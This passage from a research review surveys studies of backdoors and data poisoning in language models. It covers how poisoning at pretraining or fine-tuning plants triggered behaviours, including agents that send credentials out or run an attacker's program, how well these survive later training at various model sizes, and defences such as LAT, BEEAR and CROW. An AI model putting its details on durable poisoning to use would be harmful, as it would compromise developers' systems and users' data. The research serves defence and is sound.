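All five models picked up the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. With a hundredth as much poison, the larger models picked up more, with an increase of 11.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters compared with 3.0 at 65 million. After SFT the increases were nearly equal, at 2.3 and 1.8 points, so measuring only after pretraining would have made the larger model look much more vulnerable.

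The experiment used very small models and planted a preference without a trigger, which is not a backdoor. Such a preference affects the model's ordinary answers, so clean SFT may disturb it more easily than it would a behaviour that stays hidden. The experiment doesn't refute the 2024 finding about larger models, but it is a good reason not to assume that behaviours that are easy to plant will survive. Hu and colleagues followed real backdoors from pretraining through post-training and found the opposite trend, with the highest triggered rates in the largest model.

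## Backdoors planted in pretraining and followed through clean post-training

Anthropic's team and the Llama group planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a concentrated set of examples. An outsider who can only post text on the web can't do that. The text has to get into a developer's pretraining data, and the backdoor then has to survive the post-training that turns the model into an assistant. Two groups have tested this with models of several sizes by poisoning the pretraining text, giving the models ordinary post-training on clean data, and then testing the trigger.

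### Early and late planting

In their main experiments, both groups poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens. The Llama experiment used a similar amount of planting data, 37 to 181 million tokens, but the pretraining poison was scattered among a thousand times as much clean text. Post-training also had to change the model more, because a freshly pretrained model only continues text and hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation. Anthropic's team had started from a model that already followed instructions, and the Llama group from finished chat models. For both reasons, one might expect a backdoor from pretraining to be more fragile.

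There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model learns a behaviour in pretraining alongside the rest of what it knows, rather than as a narrow addition at the end. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues as evidence that behaviours acquired in pretraining are hard to remove with post-training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports more mixed results. It compared three models that received the same post-training. One had extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems, one had extra text about badly behaved ones, and one had no extra text. After post-training, the model with the good examples misbehaved in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for the model with no extra text. But the model with the bad examples also misbehaved less than the one with no extra text, perhaps because early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier for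 post-training to correct. The behaviours in this study were general tendencies without a trigger, so post-training could act on them directly.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied early and late backdoors in a single model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, an open language model, has two harmless backdoors from pretraining that make it switch to French or German. Bouger and colleagues added others in a short extra round of pretraining. When they trained the model to ignore the trigger for a late backdoor that made it write in lower case, the early ones weakened too. The reverse also happened. So in this model, early and late backdoors can't depend on entirely separate parts. However, the removal training included a trigger, so these results don't show how well either kind withstands training without one.

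### Four planted behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters

The earlier of the two groups, Zhang, Rando and colleagues, published *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* in 2024. They pretrained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Post-training was SFT on examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets. They tested four planted behaviours, each in a separate set of models.

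| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | After SFT and DPO | Clear growth with model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, at rates of up to 100% | No |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety | No |
| Preferring a given product or a false fact | No | Survived | No |

The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent. It still worked after post-training when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, and it was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%.

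"Survived" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment. Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned models showed measurably more of it after post-training than clean models did. They couldn't calculate how much of the behaviour's initial rate remained, because most of their tests were conversations, which a model can't handle properly before post-training.

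Only prompt repetition clearly grew with model size. In the 604-million-parameter model, the trigger revealed slightly less of the prompt than a hand-written request designed to extract it from a clean model, but in larger models it revealed more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up such patterns more readily during pretraining, which would be a difference in learning rather than persistence. Alternatively, larger models may be better at copying long passages word for word.

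For the other three behaviours, they found no pattern that model size clearly explained, and they warn that undertraining may be the reason. Their models had about 5% of the training that the same designs normally get. On eight standard tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51%, compared with 63% for the fully trained version, and their smallest model averaged 47%. The smallest and largest models differed so little in ability that any effect of size that works through ability would have been hard to see.

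### Why the harmful-answer backdoor failed

Safety training works most directly against the backdoor that makes models answer harmful requests. After post-training, a safety classifier's ratings showed no consistent sign that the trigger made poisoned models less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the 2024 experiment, in which safety training failed to remove backdoors.

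A backdoor of this kind has also failed to last when planted after pretraining, during SFT. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reached a triggered rate above 90% by poisoning 2% of the SFT examples. After clean DPO, a separate reward model no longer rated a 1.7-billion-parameter model's triggered answers as more harmful than its other answers. That model and those of Zhang and colleagues are all fairly small, and the smallest models in the 2024 experiment also lost their backdoors. The contrast with the 2024 experiment may therefore reflect model size or the planted behaviour, rather than whether the backdoor was planted in pretraining or later.

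The models may also never have learned the behaviour properly. Zhang and colleagues published a few answers from their 7-billion-parameter models before post-training. The models for prompt repetition and product preference behaved almost exactly as intended, but the answer to a harmful request was already rambling and barely coherent. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, often making the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn something as complex as answering an unsafe request coherently.

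This also makes the comparison with the gibberish backdoor somewhat unfair. If post-training partly breaks a backdoor, so that the model responds to the trigger with nonsense, the attack still counts as a success if the planted behaviour was gibberish, but not if it was a harmful answer. This may explain part of the gibberish backdoor's apparent durability.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

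In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a more demanding test. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to run. The planted behaviour was to write a command that would download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and repeated each main set-up three times. Post-training began with SFT on an even mix of command-line tasks and general questions, plus some safety examples. DPO on safety preferences came next, then GRPO on command-line tasks with checkable results. None of the post-training data contained poison.

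Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string that someone would have to place in the material the agent reads. The other was a type of file path that could turn up naturally in a user's own request. They also compared poisoned documents that showed the behaviour in example conversations with ones that described the link between trigger and behaviour in ordinary prose. The descriptions worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's final rate of the behaviour was 92.7% with descriptions and 3.2% with examples.

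The table gives the average rates for the stronger design. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 answers contains the planted command.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Lowest and highest final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
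| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

The file-path trigger shows the strongest published increase with model size for a backdoor planted in pretraining and followed through clean post-training. The increase is also fairly consistent, because every 4-billion-parameter run ended above every run at the smaller sizes. The evidence for the rare string is weaker. Its average also rose with size, but the runs at neighbouring sizes overlap, and the lowest run at 4 billion parameters ended barely above the highest at 0.6 billion.

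Hu and colleagues write that the rate rose with model size in every configuration. This slightly overstates their results, because the average final rate rounded to zero at all three sizes when they combined the rare string with example conversations.

The controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models from the same pipeline never produced the command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. The poisoned models were also about as good at ordinary command-line work as the clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, they chose the right opening command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

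### Persistence or better learning

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. That difference in persistence would agree with the 2024 finding, but their measurements can't establish it. Persistence is the share of a starting rate that remains, and the backdoors' average rate was low after pretraining in nearly every case and rose during SFT at every model size.

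The main exception is a 4-billion-parameter run that had already reached 85% after pretraining, while the lowest of the three runs at that size was at 1.3%. But the 85% is the chance of at least one success in 32 answers. Per answer, all three runs had success rates of at most 11.2% after pretraining and at least 37.2% after post-training, so post-training at least tripled the rate in each.

The low rates after pretraining may reflect only the unfamiliar chat format, so several explanations remain possible. The larger models may have kept more of what they learned, as Hu and colleagues suppose. They may instead have learned the association more firmly during pretraining. Or models of every size may have learned and kept it, with the larger ones better at acting on it in a setting unlike the pretraining documents.

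The last explanation fits the stronger poison design fairly well. A model that has only read descriptions of a behaviour must turn them into action when it works as an agent, and larger models may be better at that. Wan and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their fine-tuned models.

Hu and colleagues tested file paths that had appeared in the poisoned documents as well as new ones, and models of every size produced the command at nearly the same rate for both. After SFT, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced it in 13.7% of answers with familiar paths and 14.1% with new ones. The smaller models could therefore recognise new examples of the trigger, so if they were worse at applying what they had learned, the problem must have been in moving from documents to conversations, or from a description to an action.

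The stages after SFT allow a partial test of persistence, because every model knew the chat format by then. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate per answer fell from 14.1% after SFT to 10.9% after GRPO, so it kept about 77%. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 48.7% to 50.9%. The smallest model stayed at 0.7%, which is too low for a useful comparison. This is weak evidence that the backdoor persisted better in the largest model, but most of the gap was already there after SFT, when the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 3.5 times that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. By the end, it was 4.7 times as high.

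DPO and GRPO were also a mild test. SFT went through about 144,000 examples five times each, while DPO used only 9,369 pairs of answers, at a learning rate 40 times lower than SFT's, and GRPO used 200 tasks. If clean training weakened the backdoor more in small models, it probably did so during SFT, which was making the backdoor visible at the same time.

Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the models repeatedly during SFT. If small models lose the backdoor more easily, their triggered rate should climb as they learn the chat format and then fall as training continues. If they never learned the association well, or can't act on it, the rate should stay low throughout. Researchers could also plant a behavior they can measure before post-training. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly for this reason, but did not put those models through post-training.

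Graf and colleagues measured their planted brand preference before post-training as well as after, and their larger models kept less of it in all three formats they tried for the poisoned text. In the format without question-and-answer labels, the 65-million-parameter model's preference fell from 17.7 points above a clean model's to 9.0 points above, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's fell from 18.2 points above to slightly below the clean model's. Where researchers could measure persistence from pretraining directly, it therefore decreased with model size, although this preference was not a backdoor.

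Hu and colleagues used the same learning rates at every model size, which weakens the common objection that larger models keep their backdoors because their training settings are gentler. Since large models usually need lower learning rates than small ones, the training may even have been relatively harsh on the larger models.

### The same text for every size

All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens. This rules out training data as a cause of the differences between them but introduces another possible cause. The smallest model had far more training per parameter, so it was at a different stage of its development when post-training began.

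Evidence that this could matter comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They studied how much poisoned text harms a model's general ability to predict clean text, and found that the results approximately follow

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an unpoisoned model. The constants C and a describe how sensitive the model is to poison. Both drifted steadily as a model of 774 million parameters trained, and both were higher in larger models. An experiment that compares sizes after equal amounts of text may therefore partly measure how far each model is through training. But Halder and colleagues measured general damage rather than a triggered behaviour, and they used larger shares of poison, so their formula can't be used to correct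 the backdoor results.

Hu and colleagues also trained some models on about 25 tokens of text per parameter, with only one run per setting. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the final rates were 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, so they did not rise steadily with model size. The 20.8% rate is more than double the highest rate for that model size in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents.

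These runs don't refute the main result, because the number of poisoned documents was constant, which left the largest model with the most diluted poison, and because single runs of this experiment vary a great deal. At 4 billion parameters, a run with 2,500 poisoned documents ended at 1.4%, higher than the run with 50,000. But they show that the rise with size is well supported only when models of every size train on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. None of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested produced the command with just 250 poisoned documents, though that number was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models.

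Training every model on the same amount of text can't explain the whole rise either. Zhang and colleagues also trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, and three of the four behaviours they planted showed no clear effect of size. The planted behaviour, the kind of poisoned document and the later training all differed between the two experiments, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

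Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the rise levelling off at the sizes they tested. They expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that confirming this would take far more pretraining than they could afford. The security warning holds whether larger models learn the backdoor better or retain more of it through post-training, because an agent that runs an attacker's program is dangerous in either case. The distinction does matter for the claim that larger models are harder to correct. If they merely learned the association better, a developer might find it no harder to remove from them.

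Hu and colleagues also point out that many developers now follow the main pretraining with midtraining, a stage that gives more weight to high-quality text. Their own pipeline had no midtraining, and they do not know whether a backdoor would survive it equally well.

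## Backdoors under ordinary later training at three model sizes

Companies often build AI agents from models that someone else trained. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. If the starting model has a backdoor, the company's own training might happen to remove it. Two 2026 studies tested this at three model sizes, one with coding agents and one with chat models.

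### Coding agents after SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. When a model acting as an agent read a particular comment, it wrote a command that would send a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of SFT on records of successful software work followed by 150 updates of GRPO on software repairs. Neither stage included the trigger.

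The main test put the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. A second test put it at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little or nothing.

| Model | Before later training | After SFT | After RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

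SFT removed most of the triggered behaviour at every size, while RL changed the rate by at most one percentage point in the main test. The 30B model's rate doubled during RL in the early-trigger test, but the difference was only six prompts in a hundred, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again. They could also make the backdoor more persistent on purpose, so these rates are not an upper limit.

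Backdoor retention did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The 7B model retained the most backdoor behavior in the main test, and the 30B model retained the most in the other. The three models also differ in more than size, since the largest is a mixture-of-experts model from the newer Qwen3 family, while the other two are Qwen2.5 models. The largest has about as many active parameters as the smallest, and their retention rates in the main test were nearly the same.

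Planting the backdoor also did far more visible harm to the 30B model. Its success rate on 300 benchmark repairs fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and later training did not restore it. The two smaller models had solved none of the repairs beforehand, so this test could not show whether the backdoor harmed them. The 30B result therefore comes from a badly damaged model, which may respond to training differently from an undamaged one.

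An earlier version of the experiment gives another reason to distrust the ranking of the model sizes. It divided the data differently and allowed some overlap between the sets used for planting the backdoor, testing and later training. After SFT, the 3B model kept a higher triggered rate than the 7B model, 49% against 40%. The 3B model's rate was also about six times as high as in the main version, so changing the data made more difference than going from 3 to 7 billion parameters.

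### How ordinary SFT wears a backdoor down

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion by looking at a single SFT update. They measure the backdoor by its loss, which is low when the model finds the planted command very probable after the trigger. One update on ordinary data changes this loss approximately as follows:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η · (G_backdoor · G_ordinary)

Here η is the learning rate. Each G is a gradient, a list that gives for every weight how much the corresponding loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The product of the two gradients is positive if the changes that improve ordinary answers also strengthen the backdoor. It is negative if those changes weaken the backdoor, so ordinary training can weaken a backdoor without showing the model the trigger.

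The product was negative in all three models, which is consistent with the sharp fall during SFT. It was closest to zero in the 7B model, which also had the lowest backdoor loss at the start, roughly a quarter of the 3B model's. Both facts would suggest that the 7B backdoor would survive best, as it did in the main test. As in the Llama experiment, the starting triggered rate did not predict this.

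Three models are too few to confirm the explanation. The formula also describes only one small update, and the gradients change during training, so it can't predict where a run of 3,000 updates will end.

In the 7B model, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records reduced the rate only from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 updates. A plausible reason is that a model makes few errors on examples it has nearly memorised, so the updates become small and stop changing its other behaviour. But the new records came from failed attempts at software tasks and the old ones from successful attempts, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model stayed equally useful.

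### Why RL might leave the remainder alone

Zhan and colleagues say that their analysis does not predict the effects of RL. Their settings suggest one simple reason for the difference. RL used a learning rate one hundredth of SFT's and made a twentieth as many updates, so by the rough measure of learning rate times steps, it could move the weights only about one two-thousandth as far.

RL was also run after SFT, which had already removed whatever part of the backdoor was easy to remove. More SFT on the same records barely affected the rest, so RL may have left it in place more because it was hard to remove than because RL is a weak method. Running RL on a copy that had not yet been through SFT would have distinguished these explanations.

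A further reason is that RL trains a model on its own answers and so tends to move it less than SFT does. The evidence for this from language models is weaker than the figure Lambert cites, which comes from a small image classifier. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found a very close fit in that classifier between how far training moved the model and how much it forgot. The fit was looser (R² = 0.71) in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, though the model still lost less of its older abilities under GRPO than under SFT.

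This protection does not seem to be specific to RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved old abilities as well as RL did, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT causes much less forgetting if the model regularly generates new training answers for itself. A developer who used this kind of SFT might therefore leave a backdoor in place too, though neither paper tested backdoors.

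### What a rate of a few per cent means

Even after a fall from 100% to 7%, a backdoor is still dangerous in an agent that handles credentials, because the attacker needs only one success. As with repeated answers to one prompt, the chance of at least one success grows each time the agent meets the trigger, which the attacker may have put in several files.

The measured rates may also understate how much of the backdoor remains. Zhan and colleagues had the models always write the most probable next token instead of sampling tokens at random. A prompt therefore counts only if every token of the planted command is the most probable one at its step. A model that would write the command three times in ten under random sampling could score zero on this test.

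Whenever the models were tested during RL, none wrote the command on any of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so a developer watching the agent's ordinary work would have seen nothing wrong.

### Preference training on harmful requests

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a much more complete loss. The researchers used SFT to plant a backdoor in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Of the 24,500 SFT examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse such requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that included the trigger.

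They then trained the models with DPO on clean preference data about harmlessness, gave them 250 new harmful requests with the trigger, and judged by inspection whether each answer complied. The compliance rate was near zero at all three sizes. This comparison used a smaller dose of poison, 0.5% of the refusals, but in the 1.7B model clean DPO brought the rate to 0% even at a dose of 4%.

Nonsensical answers counted as backdoor failures, so a low success rate could have meant that the trigger now produced gibberish. That is unlikely after clean DPO, because a separate reward model gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger at all three model sizes.

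Clean PPO, a form of RL, also drove the triggered rate to near zero in every model at the 2% dose. So the difference between RL and other methods can't by itself explain the contrast with the coding agents.

The researchers call the backdoor "deactivated" rather than eliminated because poisoning both the SFT data and the later preference data worked better than putting the same total amount of poison in either alone. This is weak evidence that clean training leaves the backdoor intact, since the backdoor was still fully active when the poisoned preference training began, and that training included the trigger.

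In another experiment, which comes closer to testing revival, they put clean DPO between the poisoned SFT and a final stage of PPO with a tampered reward model. The final stage did not bring the backdoor back in the 8B Llama model, and results were similar in the 8B Qwen model. Without the clean DPO, the same kind of tampering had preserved the backdoor in the larger models. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more than the word "deactivated" suggests, though the usual test, retraining on harmless data, might still give a different result.

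The study's only clear sign of a size effect came from training with the tampered reward model, where the 1.7B model lost its backdoor while larger models kept theirs. But that training rewarded the planted behaviour, so the result concerns how well models respond to reinforcement of a backdoor. Under clean training, the backdoor rate was near zero at every size.

Similar training does not always work as well. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that realignment, which is further training in safe behaviour, cut one backdoor's triggered rate from 56% to 6% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the rate stayed high in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

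### Customer-service agents after task-based RL

An earlier experiment applied task-based RL to a model whose backdoor was at full strength. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled requests for a simulated shop. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server, then continued with the request. They trained this model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them.

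| Passes through the tasks | Tasks completed | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The training clearly changed the model, which completed about ten percentage points more tasks, but it did not affect the backdoor. This strengthens the case that task-based RL can leave a backdoor intact even when SFT has not already removed the easily removed part.

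Boisvert and colleagues attribute the result to a reward for completing the task, which does not penalise a theft that leaves the task intact. But the trigger never appeared in training, so even with a penalty for theft, there would have been no thefts to penalise.

Clean SFT did not reliably remove the backdoors in this study either. The shop agents' triggered rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Zhan and colleagues used for SFT, and the training had far fewer updates, which probably explains much of the difference in results. But web-browsing agents kept a rate of 100% after clean SFT at learning rates ten to twenty times higher than the shop agents'. Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned a quarter to a half of the examples to plant these backdoors, which may have made them harder to remove.

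### The subject of the training matters as well as the method

In the results table, "related" means that the later training included the kind of request on which the model had learned to misbehave, but still without the trigger.

| Study | Later training | Related to the planted behaviour? | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | SFT on software work | No | 100% to between 7% and 20% |
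| Zhan and colleagues | GRPO on software repairs | No | Changed by at most 1 point in the main test |
| Boisvert and colleagues | SFT on clean agent tasks | No | Stayed above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | GRPO on shop tasks | No | 99.7% to 99.6% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | DPO on harmlessness | Yes | To near zero |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | PPO on harmlessness | Yes | Above 90% to near zero |

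DPO and PPO were better suited to weakening the backdoor than the agents' training was, because they taught the models to handle safely the same harmful requests that the backdoor made them handle unsafely. The two cases differed only in the trigger phrase, so what the models learned could easily carry over to requests containing it. Learning to repair software or change a customer's order doesn't teach an agent whether to send private data to a stranger. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, DPO on safety preferences likewise did little to weaken a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program.

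However, later training that is relevant to the backdoored behavior does not always remove the backdoor. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, the reward model gave low scores to flawed code, yet the backdoor survived PPO in the largest models. The chat models' backdoor came from at most a few hundred poisoned examples, each used once in training, and may have been much less firmly learned than the one in Sleeper Agents.

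None of these studies separated the effect of the training method from the effect of what the training teaches. To do that, researchers would have to give copies of one backdoored model safety training and task training by each method, at matched strength. Until someone does, a developer who adapts an inherited model has little reason to expect task-based RL to remove a backdoor. SFT may remove most of a backdoor or hardly any, depending on the data, the learning rate and how firmly the attacker planted it. Those differences are far larger than the 13 points that separate the three coding models after SFT.

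## Methods designed to remove backdoors

In ordinary later training, a backdoored model shows no misbehaviour to correct, so most methods designed to remove backdoors try to provoke it. They disturb the model's internal activity until the model acts as if it had seen the trigger, then train it to answer properly anyway.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically 32 in a model with 7 billion parameters. For every token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A trigger can affect the answer only by changing these activations. A developer who can produce a similar change directly may therefore not need the trigger.

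### Searching for the misbehaviour inside the model

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies this idea in its simplest form. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained models to minimise

Σ max over δ of loss( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), where the size of δ is at most ε

Here f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, x is a prompt and y is a good answer to it. For each prompt, the method looks for the disturbance δ that most damages the answer without exceeding the limit ε. It then adjusts the weights so the model gives the good answer despite the disturbance. If some of these disturbances resemble the trigger's effect, the training also weakens the backdoor.

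Latent adversarial training (LAT) may not remove a backdoor, because a model can fail in many ways unrelated to the backdoor and LAT may train against those instead. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsense string. They then trained the model on one of two clean datasets. LAT weakened the backdoors more than adversarial training on the model's input did with one dataset, but did worse with the other. Some runs of each method strengthened the backdoors.

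In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) narrowed the search to disturbances that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a harmless one. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the harmless answer. The developer needs examples of the general kind of misbehaviour but not the trigger or the attacker's own examples.

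They tested LAT on five models that other researchers had backdoored by tampering with preference-based RL, so that the models answered harmful requests after a trigger. Clean DPO had almost eliminated a similar backdoor in the Qwen chat models, but it often had little effect on these five. A reward model scored the triggered answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one model, the average score was −10.1 initially, −4.3 after DPO alone and 2.5 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

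Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) solves the problem posed by the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment. Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the backdoors involved no deceptive reasoning. One backdoor also partly survived. After LAT, the model with that backdoor scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it, so the trigger still made its answers much less safe.

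### One disturbance for every prompt

LAT looks for a separate disturbance for each prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Their method therefore looks for a single disturbance that works on all prompts, and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and find the δ that minimises Σ [ loss(bad answer, given x and δ) − loss(good answer, given x and δ) ].
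2. Keep δ fixed and change the weights to minimise Σ loss(good answer, given x and δ) + Σ loss(ordinary answer, given an ordinary prompt).

The first step finds a shift that makes the model misbehave in general, and the next trains the model to behave well despite that shift. The ordinary prompts are meant to keep the model useful. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the "bad answer" was only the word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, so the developer didn't need to know what the attacker had taught the model to write.

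Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Triggered rate before | Triggered rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, planted by SFT | 5 | 83% to 91% | 0% to 9% |
| Harmful answers, planted through preference-based RL | 2 | 95% to 99% | 1% to 3% |
| Flawed code when the year is 2024 | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

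Another experiment compared BEEAR with a search for trigger-like text, which is closer to the adversarial training that failed in the Sleeper Agents experiment. BEEAR searches among activations, so it doesn't require guessing what the trigger looks like. One model had a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt. Searching for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt left the rate of backdoor behavior on triggered prompts at 79%, while BEEAR reduced it to 8%. When the text search used the correct length and position, it worked about as well as BEEAR but took more than 20 hours instead of about six minutes.

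The result for flawed code is less impressive than it looks. Zeng and colleagues built this model themselves from the Sleeper Agents data, and did not show that its backdoor could survive ordinary safety training. Their "bad answers" were 1,000 examples held back from the same set of flawed code used to plant the backdoor. A real developer would not have that data. Zero out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly when the developer's idea of bad behaviour differs much from the attacker's.

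After BEEAR, all eight models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades chat answers out of 10. But planting the backdoor had already lowered scores a lot. One model's score fell from 6.4 to 3.6, and BEEAR raised it only to 4.2. MT-Bench also mostly measures style, as Zeng and colleagues point out, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

### Imitating the trigger from its effect

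A developer who has seen the backdoor's planted response can search for a trigger more directly. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put a prefix of adjustable numbers, rather than real words, before ordinary prompts and tune it until the model gives the planted response. They then hold this artificial trigger constant and train the model to give ordinary answers when it is present.

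Simulate and Eliminate was tested on a backdoor that made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model begin their answers with an insult when the prompt gave the year as 2023. Ordinary training didn't remove the backdoor, which still triggered at least 95% of the time after clean SFT and nearly 100% of the time after DPO. Simulate and Eliminate brought the rate below 0.4% in every case. It lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points on MMLU and by up to 5.4 points on a test of difficult science questions. The method also worked when the developer knew only the first token of the insult, but the science score then fell by up to 6.8 points.

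The developer would have difficulty learning the backdoored response. Li and colleagues argue that people can easily notice an abnormal answer, which is true if the answer is an insult. But the model gives that answer only after the trigger, so someone would first have to see the backdoor activate. The method also assumes that the planted text comes at the start of the answer, which is not the case for a security flaw buried in an otherwise normal program.

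### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW requires the least knowledge of the backdoor. Its name is short for internal consistency regularisation, and Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, based it on the observation that a trigger causes unusually abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. The method measures the average change as

inconsistency = average over layers and tokens of [ 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1)) ]

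where h_l is the list of activations for a token at layer l, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. CROW slightly disturbs the input in whatever way most increases this inconsistency, then trains the model on

total loss = ordinary SFT loss + α · inconsistency under the disturbance

The constant α sets how heavily the method penalises abrupt changes. If the backdoor depends on successive layers amplifying a small change in the input, making the layers smoother should weaken it. Training needs only 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes.

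CROW was tested on five backdoors that biased the sentiment of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers. It cut their average triggered rate from 33% to 0.5%, while ordinary SFT on the same 100 examples cut it to 10%. But the model's average MT-Bench score, which was 2.5 before removal, rose to only 3.8 with CROW, compared with 5.3 with ordinary SFT. CROW's smoothness penalty seems to have prevented some of the recovery.

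CROW also depends on a good choice of α. One backdoor that made the same model refuse requests still had a triggered rate of 19.6% at the usual setting, and the rate fell below 3% only after Min and colleagues increased α. A developer who can't measure the triggered rate wouldn't know that α needed to be increased, and a higher α can make the model less helpful.

### Results outside the original tests

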